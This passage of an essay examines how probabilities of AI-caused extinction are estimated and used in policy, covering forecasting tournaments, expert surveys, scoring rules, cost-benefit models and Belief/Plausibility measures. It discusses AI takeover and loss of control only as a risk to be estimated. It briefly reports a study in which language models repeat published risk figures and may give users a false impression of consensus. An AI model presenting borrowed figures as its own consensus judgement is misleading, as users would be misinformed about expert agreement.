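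A number might still do harm if decision makers trusted it too much. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this with 208 students at the National War College, most of them senior military officers, and 1,458 people recruited online. Each read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to aid local forces against insurgents. Some, chosen at random, received the odds in words and others in numbers. In one version of the rescue, for instance, analysts thought it either "likely" or "65% likely" that the hostages were at the suspected site. Another 199 military students read only about the rescue. Everyone rated their support for the operation, and for waiting for more information, on seven-point scales.

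The numbers did not make any group more reckless on average. Among the online participants, they lowered average support by 0.45 points. Among the 199 students, support fell from 5.33 to 4.52 and willingness to wait rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Among the War College students, support fell by only 0.10 points, which could easily have been chance.

The group given numbers may have been more cautious because they believed the danger was greater. They read that the chance of harm to civilians was 35%, while the other group read that harm was "unlikely". An earlier review, which Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser use elsewhere in their paper, found that people typically take "unlikely" to mean about 16%. This explanation would support Kent's complaint about words, but it would not show that numbers themselves make people careful.

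It is also unclear whether such caution would make a legislator more or less likely to support regulation. The participants were judging a dangerous operation. An executive who became more cautious might delay training a more powerful AI system, but a senator might see a costly new law as the risky step and ask for more evidence before voting for it.

Numbers had a clearer drawback for the people making the estimates. In a second experiment, participants estimated the chances that statements about foreign policy were true. War College students who answered in percentages had errors about 14% larger than those who used words, because they chose extreme probabilities more often. Among the more accurate half of participants, the difference was not statistically significant.

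People are also overconfident when they express their judgements in words. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgements by 1,894 national security officials from over forty countries. Statements to which they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and those they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. Some officials first spent about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their average Brier score, on which lower is better, was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others. This was an improvement, but they would have scored 0.25 by answering 50% to every question.

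Friedman also found that officials were too ready to believe whatever statement he asked them about. He asked some for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance of the reverse. Across 280 such questions, the average answers to the two versions added up to 110% instead of 100%. Surveys about AI usually ask for the chance of a catastrophe, so their estimates may be too high for the same reason. Researchers could easily check this by asking half of the experts for the chance that no catastrophe happens.

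### What a small reduction in risk is worth

Governments already have a way to use probabilities of death. American regulators compare a safety rule's cost with the number of deaths it is expected to prevent, multiplied by the "value of a statistical life". The current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million. It reflects what people would pay for small reductions in risk, not the price of a particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a one in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

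The same arithmetic works for extinction. The United States has about 340 million people, so a policy that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be worth

340,000,000 × 0.001 × $14.2 million ≈ $4.8 trillion

or $14,200 per person. The sum leaves out the rest of the world and all future generations. It also treats a 0.1% chance that everyone dies as no worse than 340,000 certain deaths, although many people would consider extinction worse.

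The probability in this formula is the reduction in risk, not p(doom). Two officials who agree that a law would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points will value it equally, even if one puts the total risk at 10% and the other at 1%. If they instead agree that it would remove a tenth of the total risk, the law is worth $48 trillion to the first official and $4.8 trillion to the second.

The formula can also reveal a probability that nobody has stated. Suppose officials turn down a $10 billion programme that they believe would halve the risk of extinction. If cost was their only reason, they have acted as if that risk were below about four in a million. They may never have considered that figure, and might reject it if they saw it. This is one of the better arguments for stating a probability, because the decision implies one even if officials decline to give it.

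Stanford economist Jones (2025) applies this reasoning to national budgets in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starting with Covid-19. The pandemic threatened to kill roughly 0.3% of Americans, and the country gave up about 4% of a year's GDP as people cut back their activity. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. Jones accepts that the comparison has many limits, including that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount for Covid.

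In his model, a society chooses between consuming its income and spending some of it to reduce a single risk of extinction. The best share of income to spend, *s*, satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. If η is 0.01, δ is 1% and *v* is 180, all of which Jones considers low, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so the society should spend almost 1.8% of its income.

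His full calculation gives much higher figures. He assumes a 1% risk over ten years, half of which no amount of spending could remove, and that spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of the rest. Optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. When he varies the assumptions at random, optimal spending averages above 8% of GDP and is at least 1% in most cases.

These results depend heavily on the assumed probability. With Jones's other baseline assumptions unchanged, optimal spending in his model is almost 40% of GDP if the risk is 10%, and nothing if it is below about 0.24%. Someone who accepted the 0.01% that Ball gave in his debate with Tegmark would therefore spend nothing. The results also depend on how much the spending would reduce the risk, which nobody has measured. A cheap measure that worked better than Jones assumes could be worthwhile even at Ball's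 figure.

Cost-benefit analysis can also favour taking a risk. In earlier work, Jones asked what chance of extinction people should accept for much faster economic growth. He was surprised to find that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also helped people live longer. A company could cite that result as easily as a campaigner could cite the 15.8%.

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley want governments to apply the method to catastrophes in general. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, take Ord's estimates for the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the chance that at least one of the catastrophes happens is

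1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

Spread evenly over the century, this estimate comes to about 1.85% a decade. It covers only catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion of the world's roughly 9 billion people, so an average American's risk of dying in one is about 1% over the next decade, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley admit that the danger may be lower this decade than later, and that their estimates for AI are the most speculative of the three. But they point out that the estimates don't have to be accurate. A policy is often worth its cost if the risk is above some low level, so officials who disagree about the exact number can still agree on what to do.

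A cost-benefit calculation may persuade civil servants who have to justify a budget, but many voters and politicians find such calculations dull, and some dislike putting a price on lives at all. A policy that passes a cost-benefit test will usually need other arguments to win votes.

### Enormous stakes and tiny probabilities

If extinction is bad enough, even a tiny chance of preventing it seems to justify almost any expense. Philosophers compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because an infinite reward outweighs any doubt about whether he exists. Häggström points out that a one in a million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, or 10 billion if the loss includes the 10¹⁶ people who, on one estimate, could live on Earth in the future. With the largest estimates of the future population, even a probability of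 10⁻³⁰ gives trillions of expected deaths, and by that reasoning crossing a street would be too risky.

One reply is to count only people who are alive now. Shulman and Thornley recommend this to governments, partly because the argument from future generations "overshoots" by requiring living people to make extreme sacrifices for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters would never accept. They believe ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk of existential catastrophe almost as much. If people want to do more for the distant future, such as building refuges from which civilisation could recover, governments can fund that too. Häggström also now regards future generations as an impractical detour when he argues for action on AI.

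Counting only living people limits the stakes. At $14.2 million each, the lives of all Americans are worth $4.8 quadrillion, so eliminating a 10⁻³⁰ chance of losing them is worth far less than a cent. The probabilities in the AI debate are also rarely that small. People insure their homes against disasters much less likely than 10%, so someone who believes AI poses a 10% risk of catastrophe doesn't need an exotic theory to justify worrying about it.

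A law that cost $1 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the probability of extinction by one in five million. No expert can distinguish a reduction that small from no reduction, or from an increase, which could happen if the law slowed careful developers and let a reckless one take the lead. A large p(doom) is a good reason to look for policies that would reduce the risk, but it doesn't show that a particular law would do so. The law's supporters still need evidence about how it would work.

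### Risking other people's lives

A cost-benefit test adds up gains and losses but doesn't consider whether the people in danger agreed to the risk. Häggström considers their agreement essential unless the risk is too small to need it, and discusses where to draw the line. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction from AI that a person would accept. His own is 2%, because he hopes AI will protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström won't give his own figure, but says it is far below the current risk, which he puts in double digits.

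He also warns against applying such a limit to each AI system separately, because the risks add up. If each system carried a 2% risk, humanity would have less than an even chance of surviving 35 of them. A limit therefore has to cover the total risk from all developers, which no company can work out alone.

Consent is hard to obtain on this scale. A patient can refuse an operation, but if every person on Earth could veto a technology, hardly any large project would go ahead. Yet people who can't refuse haven't really consented. Häggström proposes collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. A surgeon who asks for consent is expected to give the patient the odds, even rough ones. Voters deciding whether to accept a risk of extinction have at least as strong a claim to hear experts' estimates.

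## The case that extinction probabilities are too unreliable for policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments acting on experts' estimates, but not to experts publishing them. A government that bases a law on a forecast must be able to explain the forecast, because people have to obey the law, and it can get that explanation only from the forecaster. Someone who gives odds on a horse race doesn't have to explain them, because anyone can ignore the tip.

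The case starts from the liberal democratic principle that the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Suppose a government wants to stop companies from releasing open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. The ban would mainly hurt the people and companies who benefit from those models. If they ask why they should accept it, "experts say 10%" is a poor answer unless somebody can explain how the experts arrived at that number.

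A forecaster could persuade a sceptic to accept a probability by using past cases, a theory that predicts the event, or a judgement that people have reason to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is available for human extinction from AI.

### Past cases and theories

Any forecast from past cases depends on which cases the forecaster considers similar. The choice matters little for car accidents, where an insurer's estimate might change by a tolerable 20% depending on the drivers it looks at. Political events are harder to forecast this way. No country had ever left the euro when Greece seemed about to in 2015, but Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research gave superforecasters their name, pointed out that a forecaster could still compare a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency.

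Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this can work for political events, but they think extinction from AI is much less like anything that has happened before. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. None of these helps predict whether a company will build superintelligence or lose control of it, which are the main unknowns.

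Even thousands of relevant cases may not be enough to estimate the probability of extinction reliably. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, discusses a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. The death tolls follow a power law, meaning that attacks get rarer at a steady rate as they get deadlier. If that pattern held up to the death of everyone on Earth, the chance of extinction from terrorism in the next 50 years would be 3 in a billion. The post advises against taking this number seriously. The pattern fits attacks whose death tolls span a factor of about a thousand, and the calculation extends it by a further factor of 10 million. If the deadliest attacks got rarer even slightly faster than the pattern predicts, the probability could be a thousand times lower. AI has killed far fewer people than terrorists have, and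 its record so far comes from today's systems, which are not the ones people fear most.

A good theory can support a probability estimate when there are no past cases to count. Asteroids obey known physics, for example, so scientists can estimate the chance of an impact. For AI, several researchers have assumed that a human-level system would need about as much computation as a human brain, and then guessed how much a brain uses. Narayanan and Kapoor find these assumptions flimsy, and point out that they have no bearing on whether humans would lose control.

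There was still no better theory by 2026. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, treats as an open question whether superforecasters can usefully estimate how much an AI model's abilities would help with one particular step of a cyberattack. Estimating the probability of extinction requires many such judgements, most of them harder.

### How far the judgements differ

The remaining way to estimate the probability of extinction is judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers", and their main evidence is how widely the estimates vary.

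From June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, by Williams's count. Participants estimated the chances of various disasters, explained their reasoning and tried to change one another's minds, earning money if they succeeded. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave answers too close to zero to see on the institute's graph.

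Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap between participants' forecasts. Few participants, even among the most active, changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were carefully weighing the same evidence. It makes more sense if they were looking for evidence that they were right, which is tempting when nobody will check the forecast for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

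In comments under the announcement, some participants give more ordinary explanations: hastily written notes, a dozen mostly anonymous teammates and waits of more than a week for a reply. A better format might have changed more minds. But three of the tournament's designers had doubts about the method before it started. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote that forecasting tournaments were poorly suited to the subject because feedback comes so slowly.

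The wording of the question can matter more than who answers it. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, it showed them examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to give their estimate as "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

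titotal attributes most of this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever number is already in mind. People who answer in percentages usually think of numbers between 1 and 100, while the lightning example pulls them toward the very unlikely. Because the follow-up changed the format and added the examples together, it is impossible to tell which mattered more. Experts with a settled opinion would probably move much less, as one of the institute's employees argued in the comments, but the experiment didn't include them.

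Wording can affect experts' answers too, though. The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, which had 2,778 respondents, also asked some AI researchers for the chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within 100 years. The median was 5%, the same as for the version without a deadline. Most researchers may expect any catastrophe to come within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline.

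Their answers about the pace of progress varied more. Researchers put a 50% chance on machines outperforming humans at every task within 34 years when they were given years and asked for probabilities, but within 17 years when they were given probabilities and asked for years. Combining both versions gave a date of 2047. Yet researchers did not expect machines to be able to take over every occupation until 2116, even though occupations are made up of tasks. Grace and colleagues accept that such differences count against the accuracy of the forecasts.

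Narayanan and Kapoor also mention non-response bias, because only 15% of the researchers contacted took part in the survey. Depending on the question, 41% to 51% of respondents put the chance of extinction or a comparably bad outcome at 10% or more. The share among all the researchers contacted could be as low as 6% to 8%, if every non-respondent would have given a number below 10%, or above 90%, if they would all have given at least 10%.

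Neither extreme is plausible. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a similar survey from 2019, which had a 20% response rate, and compares respondents with non-respondents. The respondents had somewhat less influential publication records and more often worked at universities, but the comparison showed no sign of a worrying bias. But it covered careers and demographics, and researchers with identical careers can disagree about extinction.

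Surveys that add up researchers' answers can't establish how likely extinction is, but they are decent evidence that concern about it goes well beyond a handful of campaigners. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they say policymakers should ignore these surveys. They reply that a plain sentence would convey that concern better, because people read the same number so differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist at 15%. As an example of a plain sentence, they point to a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement gave no numbers. They disagree with it but admire its bluntness.

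### Why scores don't expose an overestimate

If experts disagree, a government could listen to the ones with the best record. Keeping a record requires a way to score forecasts. One is the Brier score, the squared error that Friedman used to compare numbers with words. Another is the logarithmic score, which gives a forecast with probability *p* a penalty of

−ln(p) if the event happens, and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't

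In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters in the tournament had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Lower is better for both the Brier and logarithmic scores. The Brier penalty was 0.95 for superforecasters and 0.84 for experts, and the logarithmic penalty was 3.8 for superforecasters and 2.5 for experts.

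Brier scores barely penalize forecasters for overestimating the risk of a rare event that doesn't happen. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it one in a million, and it doesn't happen. The first receives a penalty of 0.0001 and the second a penalty of practically zero. If the true probability was one in a million, the first forecaster overestimated the risk by a factor of 10,000, but could offset the penalty in their overall score with very slightly better election forecasts.

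Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show how hard it is to detect overestimates of small probabilities. Two forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always reports the true probability, and G does the same except when it is below 1%, in which case G reports 1%. F is the better forecaster, but each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better average score under the logarithmic rule, and about a trillion under the Brier rule.

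Let ε be G's floor, here 0.01. The two forecasters differ only on events whose true probability is below ε, which are a fraction ε of the total. On those events, F's average advantage is roughly proportional to ε under the logarithmic score and to ε² under the Brier score. Averaged over all events, the advantage is on the order of ε² (one in ten thousand) for the logarithmic score and ε³ (one in a million) for the Brier score. Individual scores have a variance of about 0.1, so the average of *N* scores fluctuates by about √(0.1/N) by chance. For F's advantage to stand out from this variation, *N* has to be on the order of 1/ε⁴ (10⁸) for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ (10¹²) for the Brier score.

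From this they conclude that nobody can detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare risks. The mathematics is right, but the conclusion is too strong. F and G forecast different events in their example, so luck affects each forecaster's score separately. If both forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out, and about 100,000 forecasts are enough to detect the overestimation under either score.

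An even easier check is to ignore the average score and look only at the rare events. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, the 1% was probably too high, because a true 1% chance would produce that result only about 5% of the time. A forecaster can be well calibrated overall and still be unreliable about extremes, so *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) develops more general tools for checking forecasts of them.

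A record of 300 rare events is easy to imagine for floods or machine failures. For extinction, the events would have to resemble an AI takeover closely enough that skill at predicting them carried over to predicting a takeover, and there haven't been 300 such events. The scoring problem therefore adds less to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument than they suggest, and most of the argument's force comes from the missing reference class.

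The tournament also tried reciprocal scoring, a faster form of feedback that rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. In some trials, such as forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies, it worked as well as ordinary scoring. But when there is little evidence, an easy way to predict other people's answers is to repeat the last published median. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expected future estimates to cluster without becoming more accurate.

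Language models are an extreme example of clustering. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models the question from the 2023 survey. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% among AI researchers. Almost a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the models are probably repeating what people have published, and warns that they may give users a false impression of consensus. Participants in the 2026 workshop saw promise in using language models as simulated experts, partly because their estimates can correlate closely with those of real experts, but a model that had merely memorised the experts' answers on extinction would also produce that correlation.

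Forecasts of other people's opinions can also be mistaken for probabilities of events. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, a post about the institute's newer panel of experts, the institute's 2025 report presented 23% as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The figure was actually the experts' prediction of what share of the panel would later say that progress had been rapid. The institute corrected the wording after readers complained.

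### Which way the errors run

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates are too high. Many people go into AI research because they believe the technology will change the world, and that makes it easier to believe it could end the world. In the AI safety community, a high p(doom) can be a sign of commitment. Forecasting as a hobby overlaps with effective altruism, a movement to do as much good as possible whose members have long worried about extinction. In the tournament, 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and one commenter suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

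People can also overestimate a risk because they are trying to be modest. titotal imagines a friend who knows nothing about volcanoes and gives a 5% chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years, because a lower number would seem overconfident. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so the friend's estimate is 700 times too high.

Estimates may also be too low. People who think AI will probably kill everyone may decide not to build it, so surveys of AI researchers may over-represent optimists. Kestin and Soares mention career choice as a possible source of low answers. People also tend to assume that the future will be like the present, and some avoid frightening information. Multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps can also produce an estimate that is too low. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican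 nomination by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. He hadn't allowed for the fact that a candidate who survives one stage is more likely to survive the next.

Narayanan and Kapoor know such reasons exist but set them aside, because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom should bear the burden of proof. That rule doesn't help an official find out whether the real risk is higher or lower than the published estimate, though it may be fair in a debate.

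Logarithmic scoring encourages forecasters to report the number that is right for making decisions, although Narayanan and Kapoor describe its effect as a bias. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect uncertain forecasters to choose the high end of their range. In fact, forecasters do best by reporting the mean. For someone who finds 10%, 0.1% and 0.001% equally plausible, that is about 3.4%, although the middle value is only 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor think the middle value may be closer to what people mean by a true belief. But decisions should be based on the 3.4%, because a one in three chance that the risk is 10% is enough to make the overall risk more than 3%.

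### How forecasts of AI have fared since

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the survey of May and June 2026, which asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. If AI progresses slowly until 2030 and remains a capable assistant, the median expert estimates a 2% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100. If it progresses quickly and matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work, the estimate is 10%. The corresponding estimates for 2030 are 0.08% and 1%.

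These figures can't show whether experts have become more worried since 2022, because killing a tenth of humanity is a much lower threshold than extinction. But superforecasters are no longer always less worried than experts. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the median member of the public.

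Researchers can also check some of the old forecasts. By 2025 the answers were in for 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions. On AI, both groups had expected much slower progress:

| What AI systems achieved | Chance experts had given it | Chance superforecasters had given it |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
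| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Forecasters made the opposite mistake with climate technology. They expected machines to remove 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all subjects, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and a typical participant did no better than simply predicting no change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

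The AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 expected it to take 27 years before AI could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reported a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or help to, by 2040. Part of the difference may be due to wording, since the second question also counted problems that AI only helped to solve. By March 2026, Kestin and Soares could point to AI systems that had made new contributions to theoretical physics.

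The tournament's superforecasters did worse than its AI experts at forecasting AI, which weakens one part of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. They wrote that anyone who gave the tournament's estimates any weight should prefer the superforecasters', because trained forecasters usually do better than specialists. Many superforecasters may also have given a low risk of extinction partly because they expected slow progress. In the 2026 survey, experts thought rapid progress would make a catastrophe about five times as likely, so a superforecaster who agreed with them should now raise their 2022 estimate.

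The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on the questions with known answers and their estimates of existential risk, so the results on those questions don't show that the most pessimistic forecasters were right. Someone can correctly predict that an AI will make a mathematical breakthrough without knowing whether people will keep control of that AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor had always thought it more useful to forecast milestones like these than to forecast extinction, and the record since then supports them, because anyone can see which forecasts missed. They had more doubts about how the milestones were defined. In 2024, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy, since the question defined intelligence by graduate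 exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. New results in physics are harder to dismiss as skill at taking exams. They suggest that the systems people worry about are getting closer, but they don't provide a reference class for extinction or a theory of how humans would lose control, so the essay's main argument is as strong as it was in 2024.

### Deciding without a reliable number

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction.

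A reader replied under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can know that restrictions are unnecessary or would make things worse. The reader added that a policy for a range of estimates should also work if the risk is high. This is a good reply, because a policy that has few drawbacks if the risk is 0.01% but leaves people unprotected if it is 10% suits only the lower end of the range.

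A decision not to restrict AI implies an estimate of the risk, just as turning down a safety programme does. The belief that the risk is low enough to ignore is also controversial, and reasonable people reject it, including some who built the technology. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that their estimates deserve weight in policy even though nobody has access to an objective probability. Under Narayanan and Kapoor's own principle, citizens could ask the government to justify not acting on a danger they never agreed to face.

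The principle is still useful if more burdensome policies need stronger justification. A ban on training large models would take a great deal from many people, and an unexplained 10% estimate of extinction risk doesn't justify it. A duty to report serious accidents would be a much smaller burden, and a legislator could defend it without citing a probability of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor say something similar about forecasts of economic disruption, where the stakes of a policy are lower and officials don't have to satisfy every reasonable person.

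Another reader raised a problem that better forecasting wouldn't solve. To know what a policy achieves, a government needs to know what would happen without it. This is simple with asteroids, because the danger exists whatever people do. Forecasters can estimate the chance of an impact if nobody intervenes and how much a deflection mission would lower it. If they assumed from the start that people would deflect the asteroid, they would put the risk near zero and might wrongly conclude that no mission was needed.

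AI has no such baseline, because without human activity there would be no AI and no risk. Forecasters could imagine companies making AI more capable but no safer, but the reader considered this hopelessly unrealistic, since customers want products that follow instructions and companies work on that anyway. Even climate change is easier, because a forecaster can describe a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions. The reader concluded that probabilities were "entirely useless" for existential risk from AI.

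That goes too far, because a legislator doesn't need to know the risk in a world without any safety work. They only need to compare the risk with a particular law to the risk without it, and both estimates can include whatever the companies would do anyway. The LEAP survey is a step toward this comparison because it asks about slow and rapid progress separately, but neither scenario specifies a law.

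## Proposals to describe the risk without a single probability

Some people who worry about AI catastrophe agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that a single probability is a poor guide for governments, but still want governments to act on the danger. Their proposals range from asking experts two extra questions to issuing a public warning without numbers.

### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, would keep the probability but also measure how much evidence it is based on. His May 2026 brief borrows two measures from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is 100% minus the strength of the evidence against it.

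His die has one star, two blanks and three hidden sides. One side in six certainly has a star, so your Belief that you will roll a star is 1/6. Two sides certainly don't, so the Plausibility of a star is 1 − 2/6, or 4/6. The difference between Belief and Plausibility, 3/6, is your ignorance about the hidden sides. The probability, 1/3, lies between the two.

Lohn writes an expert's judgement about AI as three numbers that add up to 1, in the form [C, N, I]. C is certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. Belief is then C, and Plausibility is 1 − N. To get a probability, he leaves ignorance out:

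p = C / (C + N)

Two experts can therefore give the same probability and mean very different things:

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Triplet [C, N, I] | [0.25, 0.75, 0] | [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] |
| Belief | 25% | 0.1% |
| Plausibility | 25% | 99.7% |
| Probability | 0.25 / 1 = 25% | 0.001 / 0.004 = 25% |

Two experts can both put the probability of AI catastrophe at one in four for different reasons. Expert A claims to know everything relevant and treats catastrophe as a matter of chance, like drawing a heart from a full pack of cards. Expert B has almost no evidence, and the little she has suggests odds of three to one against catastrophe. An official who believes A has no reason to pay for more research and must decide whether a one in four risk is acceptable. An official who believes B should want research urgently, and might want to slow AI development until the results come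 in.

The conversion to a probability is questionable, though, because it makes B's answer depend entirely on a tiny amount of evidence. If she split her ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, her probability would be 0.001 + 0.498, or about 50%. Under Lohn's formula, someone with slight evidence for a catastrophe and none against it would have to give a probability of 100%.

Lohn hopes the triplets will help explain why experts disagree so much. In one study, a group worried about AI put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 25%, while a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. Both groups could have had a Belief of 0.05%, with triplets of [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] and [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5]. They would then agree about the case for catastrophe and disagree only about the case against it. The reasons they gave suggest a deeper disagreement. The worried group stressed that more intelligent species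 had driven less intelligent ones to extinction, while the sceptics stressed that sweeping changes tend to be slow. But nobody asked either group how uncertain it was.

Lohn therefore wants policymakers to ask every expert two more questions: how certain they are that the risk will occur (or how strong the evidence for it is), and how certain they are that it will not (or how strong the evidence against it is).

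The questions are simple, but the answers are hard to combine. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If neither knows of anything that counts against it, their combined Belief is 1 − (0.85 × 0.80) = 32%, and the Plausibility is 100%. Now suppose they assign their remaining 85% and 80% to there being no catastrophe. They agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, agree on safety with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, and contradict each other on the remaining 0.29. Dempster's rule discards the contradiction and scales up the rest, so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.03/0.71, or about 4%. Yager's rule counts the contradiction as ignorance, so Belief is 3% and Plausibility is 32%.

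Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence, but AI researchers mostly read the same papers. For experts who share evidence, Lohn suggests a method closer to averaging.

Dempster's rule can go badly wrong when experts contradict each other. In an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, and another is 99% sure that the patient has concussion. Each gives a brain tumour the remaining 1%. The rule then gives a tumour a probability of 100%, because it is the only diagnosis that both doctors consider possible.

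Lohn admits that the rules can give strange and varied results, and that Belief and Plausibility are still "attempts to quantify the unknowable". Experts may also be less accurate with them because they have had more practice with probabilities. His main aim is to communicate the risk more clearly.

Belief and Plausibility are hard to explain to a legislator in two minutes. If an expert reports a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%, opponents of regulation will quote the first number and campaigners the second. Lohn considers it an advantage that both words are already familiar, but in everyday English a "99.7% plausible" catastrophe sounds almost certain. He expects high Plausibility to motivate stronger policy. It may do so at first, but any danger that nobody has studied also has a Plausibility near 100%, so legislators can't use the measure to decide which dangers deserve attention.

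Alexander replied in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that anyone who wants to know how much evidence a probability is based on can ask. Lohn's proposal mostly amounts to making sure someone asks, so the two positions are closer than they look.

Probabilities can also express ignorance. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian statistics, which starts with an expert's estimate and gives a rule for revising it after each new test of an AI model. The expert can give a distribution instead of a single number, and make it wide if she knows little. Lohn objects that the evidence rarely justifies the shape she has to choose for the distribution, such as a bell curve. A plain range avoids this problem. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an evaluator who replaces "40%" with "between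 25% and 50%". A range and a sentence about the evidence would be more useful to most legislators than a triplet.

### Scenarios for underwriters to price

Lohn's experts know which event they are judging, but *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can list everything that might go wrong with frontier AI. This uncertainty goes further than the kind the economist Frank Knight described, in which people know the possible events but not their probabilities.

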